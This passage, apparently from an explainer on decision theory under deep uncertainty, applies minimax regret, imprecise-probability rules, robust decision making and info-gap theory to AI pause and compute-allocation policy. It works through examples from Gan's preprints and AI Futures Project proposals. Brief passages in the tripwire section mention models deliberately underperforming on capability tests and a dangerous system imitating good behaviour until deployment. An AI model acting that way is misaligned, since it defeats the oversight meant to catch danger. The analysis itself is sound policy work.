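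Other defenders replace Chernoff's condition with a weaker one. The economist Jörg Stoye, continuing work on axioms that John Milnor began in 1951, showed that minimax regret follows from a set of conditions that includes this one:

- If some existing option is at least as good as the new option in every state, adding the new option cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen.

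*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses the same condition for its version of the rule. A different existing option can satisfy it in each state. A sprint worth 95 in an easy world therefore could not have any influence, because fast development is better in that world and a pause is better in a hard one. The sprint worth 150 can, because it is the best option in an easy world.

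*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this condition also rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product because a clearly worse version is sold beside it. Adding some irrelevant options therefore cannot change the choice under minimax regret, although adding the sprint can.

The weaker condition shows that the rule is consistent in its own way, but its result in this example is still hard to defend. Fast development has a lower expected value than the pause if the probability of a hard world is above 25%, and a lower one than the sprint if it is below about 56%, so at every probability at least one of the other options is better. Under minimax regret, fast development would also lose to either of them if only two options were available, and it wins only when all three are.

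Allowing lotteries removes this problem. The best lottery gives the sprint a 41% chance and a pause a 59% chance, so it never selects fast development. Its largest regret is about 41. But a government following the rule would then have to accept a large chance of the most dangerous option, which it would not have considered before someone proposed it.

Because the choice depends on which options are listed, it can also be manipulated. Planners already use minimax regret for flood defences and waste management, sometimes under the name "Least Worst Regret". Anderson and Zachary warn that when several firms propose projects, a firm could game the process by submitting one project that it does not expect to win in order to help another of its own.

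A company that wanted fast development could similarly insist on including the sprint. Its opponents could respond by adding a crash safety programme worth 90 in a hard world and 0 in an easy one. This would raise the largest regret of fast development to 90 and leave that of a pause at 70, so the rule would recommend a pause again. Both sides would then have reason to argue about whether the extreme options were feasible, even if neither wanted to carry them out.

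### Fixing a compute rule in advance

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret to compare simulated policies for a regulator who does not know how well safety research works. The regulator decides how one frontier laboratory divides its computing power, or compute, among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, these receive 50%, 5% and 45%, respectively.

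The paper is a preprint, and its results depend on assumed inputs. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan used in his earlier papers. He also makes assumptions about how danger grows with capability and how much knowledge extra safety compute produces.

Gan considers 13 "technologies", each a different set of assumptions about safety research and the danger it has to reduce. They differ, for example, in how productive the research is, whether its results still protect against stronger models, and whether safety work also advances capability. In some, the danger continues after the period of rapid progress ends.

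The regulator has to choose fixed shares of compute before learning which of 13 possible technologies is the real one. The shares must keep delays and the loss of services to customers within set limits under all 13. Regret is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would be under the best fixed shares the regulator could have chosen knowing the technology.

At the baseline budget, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. In the main case, which Gan calls full redeployment, the laboratory can transfer its capability compute to customers as soon as that period ends. The minimax-regret rule then gives 50% of compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The table shows the results for five of the 13 technologies.

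| Technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the chosen rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% | 0 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |
| Safety work advances capability and benefits from growing compute | 59% | 36% | 5.9 |
| Danger continues at full strength afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |

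In the ten technologies where safety work does not advance capability, regret never exceeds 0.28 points at any budget Gan tested. The productivity of safety research greatly affects the risk but hardly changes which shares are best. A regulator can therefore choose nearly as well without knowing how productive the research is.

The regret is much larger when safety work also advances capability, up to 5.90 points at the baseline budget with full redeployment. Extra safety compute then causes less delay and less loss to customers. A regulator who knew this could move more compute into safety within the same budget, whereas one who doesn't know has to choose shares that would stay within the budget even without this benefit. Finding out whether safety work advances capability would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not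 reduce it.

A choice can have low regret and still be very risky. If danger continues at full strength after the period of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe under the chosen rule is 99.25%, but the regret is zero because no other fixed shares within the limits would have done better. The largest regret occurs where the risk is only 36%. A government seeing these results would probably worry more about the 99% risk and ask whether to relax the limits on delay and lost services.

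Gan adds that percentage points can hide important differences when catastrophe is almost certain. Lowering the risk from 99.98% to 99.25% raises the chance of survival from about 0.02% to 0.75%, but the change is less than one percentage point.

The regrets also depend on which alternatives Gan includes, as they did with the sprint. He compares only rules that keep the shares constant over time. When the baseline technology is known, a rule that spends more on safety early and less later can reduce the risk to 51% within the same limits. Compared with that option, the chosen rule, with a risk of 58%, has a regret of about seven points instead of zero.

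## Rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose a government's advisers agree that the probability of a hard world is between 5% and 60%, but will not narrow it further. Maximin and minimax regret do not use this range, and expected value requires a single probability. Philosophers and statisticians call such a set of values an imprecise probability, and they have proposed several rules for acting on one.

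In the running table, both acts do worse as a hard world becomes more probable, so each act's highest and lowest expected values are at the ends of the range.

| Expected value | Hard world at 5% | Hard world at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 95 | 40 |
| Pause | 79 | 68 |

### Three rules that choose one act

Maxmin expected utility selects the act whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values here are 40 for fast development and 68 for a pause, so the rule recommends a pause. Both values come from the top of the range, so the rule treats the upper bound as the true probability and recommends a pause whenever that bound is above 25%. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that the rule is the same as ordinary maximin under complete ignorance, when the range runs from 0 to 100%.

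The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the standard defence of the rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if following it. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two gambles seem equally good, a mixture of them must seem at least as good as either. For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin might be indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails, but prefer half of each bet because that guarantees half the prize.

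The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. The chooser gives some weight to the worst result of each act and the remaining weight to the best. Hurwicz devised the rule for people with no probabilities, but it also works with the lowest and highest expected values in a range. If *w* is the weight on the lowest, fast development scores 95 − 55*w* and a pause scores 79 − 11*w*. A pause scores higher when *w* is above 16/44, or about 36%.

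In the running table, choosing *w* amounts to choosing one probability from the range. A weight of 0 corresponds to 5%, a weight of 1 to 60%, and a weight of 0.36 to the break-even probability of 25%. Evidence about AI cannot determine the weight, so two officials with the same range and payoffs can still disagree because one is more pessimistic by temperament.

Minimax regret also applies to a range, comparing each act with the best act at the same probability. At 5%, a pause falls 16 points short of fast development, and at 60%, fast development falls 28 points short of a pause. A pause has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it. With bounds *l* and *u*, the maximum regret is 20 − 80*l* for a pause and 80*u* − 20 for fast development, so the rule selects a pause when the midpoint of the range is above 25%. Here the midpoint is 32.5%.

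These rules can give different answers once the government has a middle course. Suppose it can also choose the good version of pacing, worth 90 in an easy world and 50 in a hard one. Pacing's largest regret over the range is only 7, so the regret rule now selects it. Its lowest expected value is 66, slightly below the 68 for a pause, so maxmin expected utility still selects the pause. Hurwicz's rule selects pacing for any weight between about 21% and 82%.

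### A rule that permits both acts

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a more permissive rule called E-admissibility. It permits any act that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. Fast development is best below 25% and a pause is best above it, so with a range of 5% to 60% the government may choose either.

E-admissibility permits both acts, but this does not mean that they are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if a pause became worth one more point in both worlds, the break-even probability would fall only from 25% to 23.75%. The range would still contain values on both sides of it, so E-admissibility would still permit both acts.

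*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to work by Anthony DiGiovanni, describes him as applying similarly demanding reasoning to AI. He argues that nobody has a justified reason to prefer pausing AI to continuing, or the reverse, because each does better in some scenarios. The reply recommends comparing worst cases instead, but that comparison also ends in a tie, since reckless developers might build a misaligned system during a pause. The running table avoids this tie only by assuming that the pause usually holds.

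A permissive rule at least responds sensibly to better evidence. Troffaes notes that narrowing the range of probabilities can only remove acts from the permitted set, whereas maxmin expected utility usually selects a single act even under complete ignorance. But a government must still choose when the rule permits both acts. Levi allowed people to add further conditions based on their values. A government that chose between the permitted acts by comparing their worst outcomes would pause.

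E-admissibility can also exclude a compromise, such as the poor version of pacing, which is worth 85 in an easy world and 20 in a hard one. This version has a higher expected value than a pause if the probability of a hard world is 5%, and a higher one than fast development if it is 60%. Neither alternative is better than pacing across the whole range, so a related rule, maximality, permits pacing. E-admissibility excludes it because at every probability at least one of the other acts is better.

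Maxmin expected utility sometimes requires choosing an option that is not the best at any probability in the range. In an example from Troffaes, a coin has a chance of heads between 28% and 70%, and maxmin expected utility selects, from six options, the one that pays 2.35 whichever side comes up. But an option that pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails is better if the chance of heads is above 35%, and one that pays 4 for tails and nothing for heads is better if it is below about 41%, so at least one of them is always better than the safe option. A lottery with an 80% chance of the 3-or-2 option and a 20% chance of the tails option would pay 2.40 on average, whichever side came up.

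### Why use a range?

One argument for ranges comes from a choice problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a version in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

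No single probability for blue can explain both preferences. Someone who maximises expected value prefers red to blue only if red is more probable, and prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if blue is more probable. Maxmin expected utility can explain both because it compares bets by their lowest chance of winning. The probability of blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

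These choices are weak evidence about how people ought to decide. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than earlier work suggested. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people may behave as if the person offering the bet could manipulate the odds, which would make avoiding the unknown colours reasonable even for someone who doesn't use a range of probabilities.

A better argument for using a range is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses can be confident that the chance of heads is near 50%. Someone who knows nothing about another coin might also say 50%, but only because they have no reason to favour either side. A range can represent this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi thought that declining to give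 one number could reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one.

People who prefer single probabilities can reply that they also recognise the difference, because one more toss would change their estimate for the unknown coin much more than for the familiar one. The difference matters if they expect to learn more before choosing, but if they have to bet now, they will still treat the coins alike.

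### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single, exact probability. He imagines someone who knows that they will receive offers of two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it does not.

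Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Suppose the person puts the probability of rain between 10% and 80%. Bet A is worth taking on its own only if the probability is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. A permissive rule therefore allows the person to refuse A and then refuse B, passing up the guaranteed $5.

A ministry could make the same mistake with two AI policies. One might gain 15 points if alignment is easy and lose 10 if it is hard, while the other would lose 10 if it is easy and gain 15 if it is hard. If the ministry considers them separately, a permissive rule allows it to reject both, although together they would gain 5 points in either case.

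One way to avoid the mistake is to act on the midpoint of the range, 45% for rain. Elga objects that evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to justify betting as if the probability were exactly 45%. This objection applies to the regret rule, which uses the midpoint in the running table, and to Hurwicz's rule with a fixed weight. A defender of either rule can answer that the exact cutoff comes from the decision rule and is not a claim about the evidence.

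Another solution is to require anyone who has refused bet A to accept bet B. Elga replies that B has the same possible payoffs whether or not someone offered A earlier, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently in the two cases.

Elga first claimed that maxmin expected utility also allows people to refuse both bets, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, partly in response to Sahlin and Weirich. A person who follows the rule and thinks ahead knows that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and gain nothing, but if they accept A, they will accept B to secure the $5. The rule therefore requires them to accept both. Elga adds that the rule can require people to pay to avoid learning relevant information.

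Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept a rule that permits refusing both bets, as long as it does not require refusing both.

Even if Elga is right, his argument does not rule out using a range for AI policy. It concerns one perfectly rational person, and he accepts that two such people with the same evidence might have different exact probabilities. A range of 5% to 60% can simply represent disagreement among the advisers. Elga also notes that his argument does not count against Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory if people treat that theory as advice for those who are not perfectly rational. His two bets are still a good reason for a government to consider related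 AI policies together.

### Who sets the bounds?

The advisers' choice of bounds can determine the decision before anyone applies a rule. The table keeps the lower bound at 5% and varies only the upper bound.

| Rule | 5–20% | 5–30% | 5–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Fast | Pause | Pause |
| Hurwicz's rule | Fast | Pause if the weight on the worst is above 80% | Pause if the weight on the worst is above 36% |
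| Regret over the range | Fast | Fast | Pause |
| E-admissibility | Fast | Either | Either |

Raising the upper bound from 20% to 30% reverses the recommendation of maxmin expected utility. The lower bound has no effect on that rule here. If 99 advisers said 5% and one said 30%, the rule would require the government to pause because of that one estimate. Minimax regret over the range gives less weight to the highest estimate, but it also doesn't account for how many advisers are near each end.

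The experts' estimates are so far apart that a range including all of them would be almost useless, because the rules would be close to ordinary maximin and minimax regret. Someone therefore has to decide which estimates to exclude. Elga describes a 1982 proposal by Gärdenfors and Sahlin to grade each candidate probability by its reliability and apply maxmin expected utility only to those that are reliable enough. This gives people a reason to exclude an estimate, but they still have to agree on a standard of reliability.

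A company that wants to develop fast would prefer an upper bound of 24%, and its critics would prefer 26%. The government could reduce the influence of these interests by deciding how to set the bounds before it asks for estimates. For example, it could drop the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates.

The advisers should also avoid counting caution twice. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set of probabilities comes from a person's preferences, so it can reflect their caution as well as their evidence. If advisers raise the upper bound from 20% to 30% as a precaution, and officials then apply maxmin expected utility to the wider range, the government will pause even though the advisers considered 20% the highest credible figure.

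### Averaging the experts

A government could instead combine the experts' probabilities into one number and maximise expected value. The simplest method, linear pooling, takes the average. If one expert says 5% and another says 60%, the average is 32.5% and the government should pause.

Other ways of averaging can give a different answer. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the experts' odds and, with two experts, take the square root. Odds of 5 to 95 and 60 to 40 then give a probability of about 22%, which favours fast development. Both calculations use the same experts and payoffs, so averaging still requires a disputable choice.

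An average also hides disagreement. Two experts who both say 32.5% have the same average as two who say 5% and 60%, but in the second case finding out who is right would be valuable. Suppose the government considers the two equally credible. If it learned that 5% was correct, it would develop fast, with an expected value of 95. If it learned that 60% was correct, it would pause, with an expected value of 68. The average of these is 81.5, while pausing without finding out has an expected value of 73.5, so settling the disagreement is worth 8 points. The government can make this calculation only if it keeps the separate estimates and their weights.

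Pooling can contradict a judgement that all the experts share. Suppose two experts both think that the difficulty of alignment is unrelated to whether a rival will break a pause. One gives a hard world and a broken pause a probability of 1/3 each, and the other gives them 2/3 each. Both averages are 1/2, so if the two events were unrelated, the probability of both would be 1/4. But the experts' probabilities for both happening are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. After pooling, a broken pause therefore raises the probability of a hard world from 50% to 56%, although neither expert thinks it is evidence of one. The pooled result misrepresents what the experts believe, but it may be reasonable for an outsider who does not know which expert to trust, since a broken pause suggests that the more pessimistic one has better judgement.

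The difficulty is more serious when people also disagree about values. Suppose two officials agree that a pause would gain 60 points in a hard world. One puts the probability of a hard world at 10% and thinks a pause would lose only 5 points in an easy world. The other puts the probability at 60% but thinks the loss would be 80 points. Their break-even probabilities are about 8% and 57%. Each official's probability is above their break-even, so both favour a pause. If the government averages their inputs, it gets a probability of 35%, a loss of 42.5 points and a break-even probability of about 41%. It should then develop fast, against the wishes of both officials.

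Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a general result of this kind in 1989, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise that gives the group one set of probabilities and one set of values is sure to respect every preference they all share. A government that kept the officials' two assessments separate would see that both favour a pause.

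## Robust decision making: policies that do acceptably across many futures

The two officials could agree on a pause while disagreeing about the probability of a hard world and how much would be lost by waiting. Robust decision making is a method for finding such agreements. Analysts test a policy under many sets of assumptions so that people can see whether it would be acceptable under their own.

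The method is meant for deep uncertainty. Reddel's forum post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* describes uncertainty as deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how probable the possible inputs are, or which results matter most. All three are in dispute for AI. Helgeson notes that engineers, policy analysts and management scientists have studied such problems largely separately from the philosophers and economists who work on decision theory.

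The approach grew out of an argument at RAND, an American research organisation, about computer models of war. When a British fleet left for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to use the two-month voyage to predict the conflict. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Steven Bankes later argued that a model too uncertain for prediction can still be useful if analysts run it many times to see what different assumptions imply. In 2003 he, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper published a planning method based on this idea.

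### The method step by step

1. List the uncertainties, the available policies, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them. For AI, the uncertainties might include how hard alignment is and how fast safety research progresses, the policies might include pauses of different lengths, and the measures might include the chance of catastrophe and the delay in benefits.
2. Build these relationships into a computer model and run each policy over hundreds or thousands of futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertain inputs.
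3. Find the conditions in which each policy fails. Statistical software searches the results for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and test it again. People may also change their goals or add options once they see the results.

In a variant that Reddel describes, analysts pick a few futures that are bad in different ways and have a computer find the best policies for each. They then test these policies in thousands of other futures, because a policy designed for one bad future may do badly in others. Throughout, they score each policy separately on each measure, so the computer produces a set of policies, none of which beats another on every measure, and people choose among the trade-offs.

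RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency that then served about 800,000 people in Southern California, to test its 2005 long-range plan. The plan was most vulnerable to a combination of much less rain, an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water, and less rainwater soaking into the groundwater basin. The researchers found that the agency could reduce this vulnerability by using water more efficiently, capturing more storm water and storing more water underground.

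### Low regret and minimum standards

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the method could work for AI. Suppose alignment is hard and a one-year pause loses 5 points, as in the earlier example. Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe under fast development or the share of that risk the pause would remove. Taking five values for each gives 25 futures. The table shows how many points better the pause is than fast development.

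| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Pause removes 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | −3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 60% | −2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 80% | −1 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 31 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The pause is worse than fast development in five futures. Four of these are in the first column, so the pause fails mainly when research removes only 5% of the risk. If an analyst reports this, the government can investigate how much of the risk research is likely to remove.

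Analysts commonly use two tests for whether a policy does well enough. One is low regret, which means the policy never does much worse than the best alternative. The pause does very well on this test, because its largest regret is 4 points in these futures and 5 in an easy world, compared with 40 for fast development.

The other way to judge a policy is against a minimum standard, and choosing a policy that meets one is called satisficing. Suppose the government requires the chance of catastrophe to be below 50%, an extremely lenient standard. Fast development meets it in 10 of the 25 futures. The pause meets it in only 14, despite its excellent result on regret. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 100% and the pause removes a quarter of it, pausing is better but still leaves a 77% chance of catastrophe, including the 2% risk from the pause itself.

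The government could now revise the policy to extend the pause for a second year whenever the danger is still above 50% after the first. If the second year removes the same share of the remaining risk as the first and has the same side effects, the policy meets the standard in 19 futures instead of 14. In the other six, the research is too weak for the level of danger, so the government would need a longer pause or a different policy.

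### Policies with tripwires

The extended pause is an adaptive policy, which means that later actions depend on what people learn. Such a policy starts with near-term actions and lists tripwires, which are signs that trigger actions agreed in advance.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend a strategy like this for AI. They would have the government avoid overregulating now but build its ability to regulate competently in case that becomes necessary. This could appeal to both people who expect alignment to be easy and people who expect it to be hard, as long as the government can recognise the need for regulation in time.

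The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a more specific tripwire. It recommends starting aggressive pacing no later than roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering. The team's median estimates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but they all favour trying a moderate version immediately.

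They also see dangers in waiting for the milestone. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. Companies might also deliberately make their models underperform on capability tests. The project expects that auditors could probably detect this by training the models on the relevant tasks and reviewing the companies' research.

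A tripwire for hard alignment would be more difficult to design than one for capability. If Hubinger is right that a dangerous system might imitate good behaviour until deployment, a tripwire based on observed behaviour could fail in the world where it was most needed.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is another way to look for robust choices. The user starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then calculates how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls below that minimum. The user then prefers the option that tolerates the largest error.

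In the running table, suppose the best estimate for the probability of a hard world is 20%, and the government wants an expected value of at least 70. Fast development achieves this if the probability is no higher than 30%, so the estimate can be too low by up to 10 percentage points. A pause achieves it up to a probability of 50%, so the estimate can be too low by up to 30 points. Under the theory, a pause is the better choice, even though fast development has the higher expected value at the best estimate, 80 compared with 76.

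The recommendation depends on the minimum value the government will accept. If it insists on 78, a pause falls short even if the best estimate is right, while fast development still meets the minimum if the estimate is off by up to 2 points. The recommendation switches at a minimum of 75, which is the value of both acts at the break-even probability.

Critics, notably the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, object that the theory is meant for severe uncertainty but searches outward from a single estimate. That estimate may be badly wrong, and an option that is safe near it may be disastrous elsewhere. In the example, a pause tolerates an error of 30 points, but that doesn't help if the true probability is 90%. Critics also regard the theory as a form of maximin, because it ranks each option by its worst result within a given distance of the estimate. The first objection applies less to robust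 decision making, because it samples the whole range of futures without treating one as the centre.

### What researchers have done for AI

No published study appears to apply the full method to the difficulty of alignment. Reddel lists AI governance among the most relevant areas for it, but only as a hope for future work. He also warns that complex models are hard to check and can take weeks or longer to run, and that officials may find the results overwhelming.

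RAND's recent work on AI shares some of the method's aims. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course advanced AI takes, and keeping its long-term options open. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for building resilience and risk management into national AI strategy.

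RAND has also run exercises in which people rehearse their response to a crisis involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Girven describes these exercises as a way for governments to test their assumptions and find measures that work under uncertainty. An exercise can reveal a failure nobody had thought of, but people can play through only a few futures, whereas a computer can run thousands.

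The greatest obstacle to applying the method in full is probably the model. Water planners have rainfall records and can measure how much water an aquifer holds, but nobody has comparable data on how safety research reduces the danger from AI systems that do not yet exist. Running a model thousands of times with different inputs does not help if every run contains the same mistaken assumption about how those inputs interact.

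### Promises that must hold whatever safety research achieves

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Gan, comes closest to applying this approach to alignment. It examines which promises a regulator can keep at every level of safety research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out, though it does not follow the whole RAND method.

The promises come from proposals by the AI Futures Project, which responded to an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies calling for tools to pace development. It describes four ways for the American government to slow its own companies:

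- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish
- a ban on using the newest models for AI research, so that only models at least nine months old, for example, could do this work
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors judging whether companies stay below it

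The project considers the risk limit the best option if done well, because it slows companies only when this makes them safer. But assessors would have to make subjective judgements under pressure from the companies, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. The project also acknowledges that 1% a month is enormously high. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

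The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing, which limits how long a regulator can delay them. The regulator might therefore want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. It would have to make these promises without knowing how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

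Gan tests the two promises in the same AI Futures Project scenario as his other papers, which has 18 months of rapid progress and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Three companies together may cause a monthly risk of about 5%, or roughly 1.6% each. He measures the productivity of safety research relative to the "fitted" value that reproduces the scenario's 40% risk under a strict safety regime. The inputs are again the project's judgements and some of Gan's own assumptions.

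Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the danger almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value.

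This minimum may not be enough, since a laboratory that spent all its computing power on safety would never develop the final model. Gan also looks for a policy that certainly works. In his "learn-then-replay" policy, the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so the path takes only an eighth of the laboratory's computing power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

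This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. Gan does not know whether some other policy could keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

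| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

The last row gives the cheapest learn-then-replay policy for a regulator who can rule out any productivity below the fitted value. Better evidence about safety research would therefore make the promises both cheaper and more credible. The longer policy designed for 0.69 would leave only a 2% risk at the fitted productivity.

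The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-then-replay policy is much safer because its risk is well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### How robust are these results?

Gan varies several assumptions. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the necessary productivity falls to 0.50 and the productivity at which learn-then-replay works falls to 0.59. But the policy then loses 43% of services over five years, since customers get nothing for the first four. A lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, such as 25% or 5%, does not change the productivity bounds, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

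Learn-then-replay is more vulnerable if early safety knowledge does not apply to later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, the policy needs productivity above the fitted value to keep both promises. Robust decision making tries to identify failure conditions like this one.

Gan also compares different kinds of rules across ten versions of the scenario, which differ in how safety research works and whether danger continues after the 18-month period. Each version starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

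| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause with the freed computing power going to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Between a fall of 74 and a rise of 24 |
| Only older models may do AI research | Between a fall of 36 and a rise of 12 |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst result in the table. A government that wanted a policy to reduce risk in all ten versions would choose one of the first two rules, although the AI Futures Project prefers the ceiling. Slowing down can increase risk because it prolongs the danger of operating existing models. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares also raise the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 points.

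The project and Gan's scenario also differ on timing. The project favors taking most of the extra time late, when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause with extra safety research works best at the very beginning, when it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps substantially only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of the early knowledge becomes useless. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start is after about nine months, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

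Starting immediately is therefore a low-regret choice in the four cases Gan compares, never more than about 3 points worse than the best starting time. But it fails the minimum standard. In the main scenario, the initial pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep the risk below the ceiling afterwards, and the deadline allows only 12. Learn-then-replay meets the standard because it keeps putting extra computing power into safety after the pause.

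These results also limit how late a tripwire can be. At full speed, the monthly risk passes the ceiling after 13.1 months, and three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. After 15.9 months, a pause that leaves safety research at its usual share of computing power would increase the chance of catastrophe, because the existing model is already very dangerous and there is little later danger left to prevent.

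Gan leaves out several practical problems. He assumes that laboratories follow the rules and that assessors can measure the risk, and he represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline. He notes that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

### Do the futures contain hidden probabilities?

The main objection to robust decision making is that choosing the futures and the standard for success implicitly assigns weights. In the earlier example, a pause is worse than fast development in 5 of the 25 futures, or 20%. If the analysts are certain that research will remove more than 5% of the risk, they will drop the first column, and the share falls to 1 in 20. If they instead add columns for 1% and 3%, it rises to 15 in 35, or 43%. Both changes affect how safe a pause looks, even though the analysts never assign an explicit probability to any future.

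A reader commenting on Reddel's post raises a similar objection, that minimising the largest regret puts all the weight on the worst cases and may sacrifice enormous gains. Analysts can leave out the least likely cases, but the reader considers any cutoff arbitrary. Reddel accepts that the objection is fair, but replies that researchers have systematic methods for selecting futures and that the people affected by the decision can help choose them.

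Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, goes further and calls the idea of deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking. Like Friedman, he argues that people's choices imply probabilities whether or not they state them. He therefore recommends cost–benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, accompanied by a written justification because the estimates will be so uncertain.

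Another reader of Reddel's post replies to this kind of argument that people can often produce a probability distribution, but reasonable distributions may support too many different decisions. It is then more useful to find out which actions are sensible under most of those distributions, and which new information would change the decision. People can accept that every choice implies a range of probabilities and still find it easier to agree on a choice than on a probability.

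This reply is convincing when analysts use the futures to find where a policy fails. In the example, a pause is worse than fast development whenever the chance of catastrophe at full speed, multiplied by the share of that chance the pause removes, is less than 5%. That boundary stays the same however many futures they place on either side of it. Governments can consider probability afterwards, and then they need to judge only whether the true values are likely to be below the boundary.

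The reply is weaker when analysts count successes, or when no policy succeeds in every future. Counting treats the chosen futures as equally probable, and when every policy fails in some future, someone has to decide which failures are likely enough to matter. Even Gan's promises depend on a judgement about probability. A regulator who rules out a productivity below 0.69 can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline, but must first decide how small a chance of a lower value is small enough to ignore.

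## Axioms the rules break, and decisions made in stages

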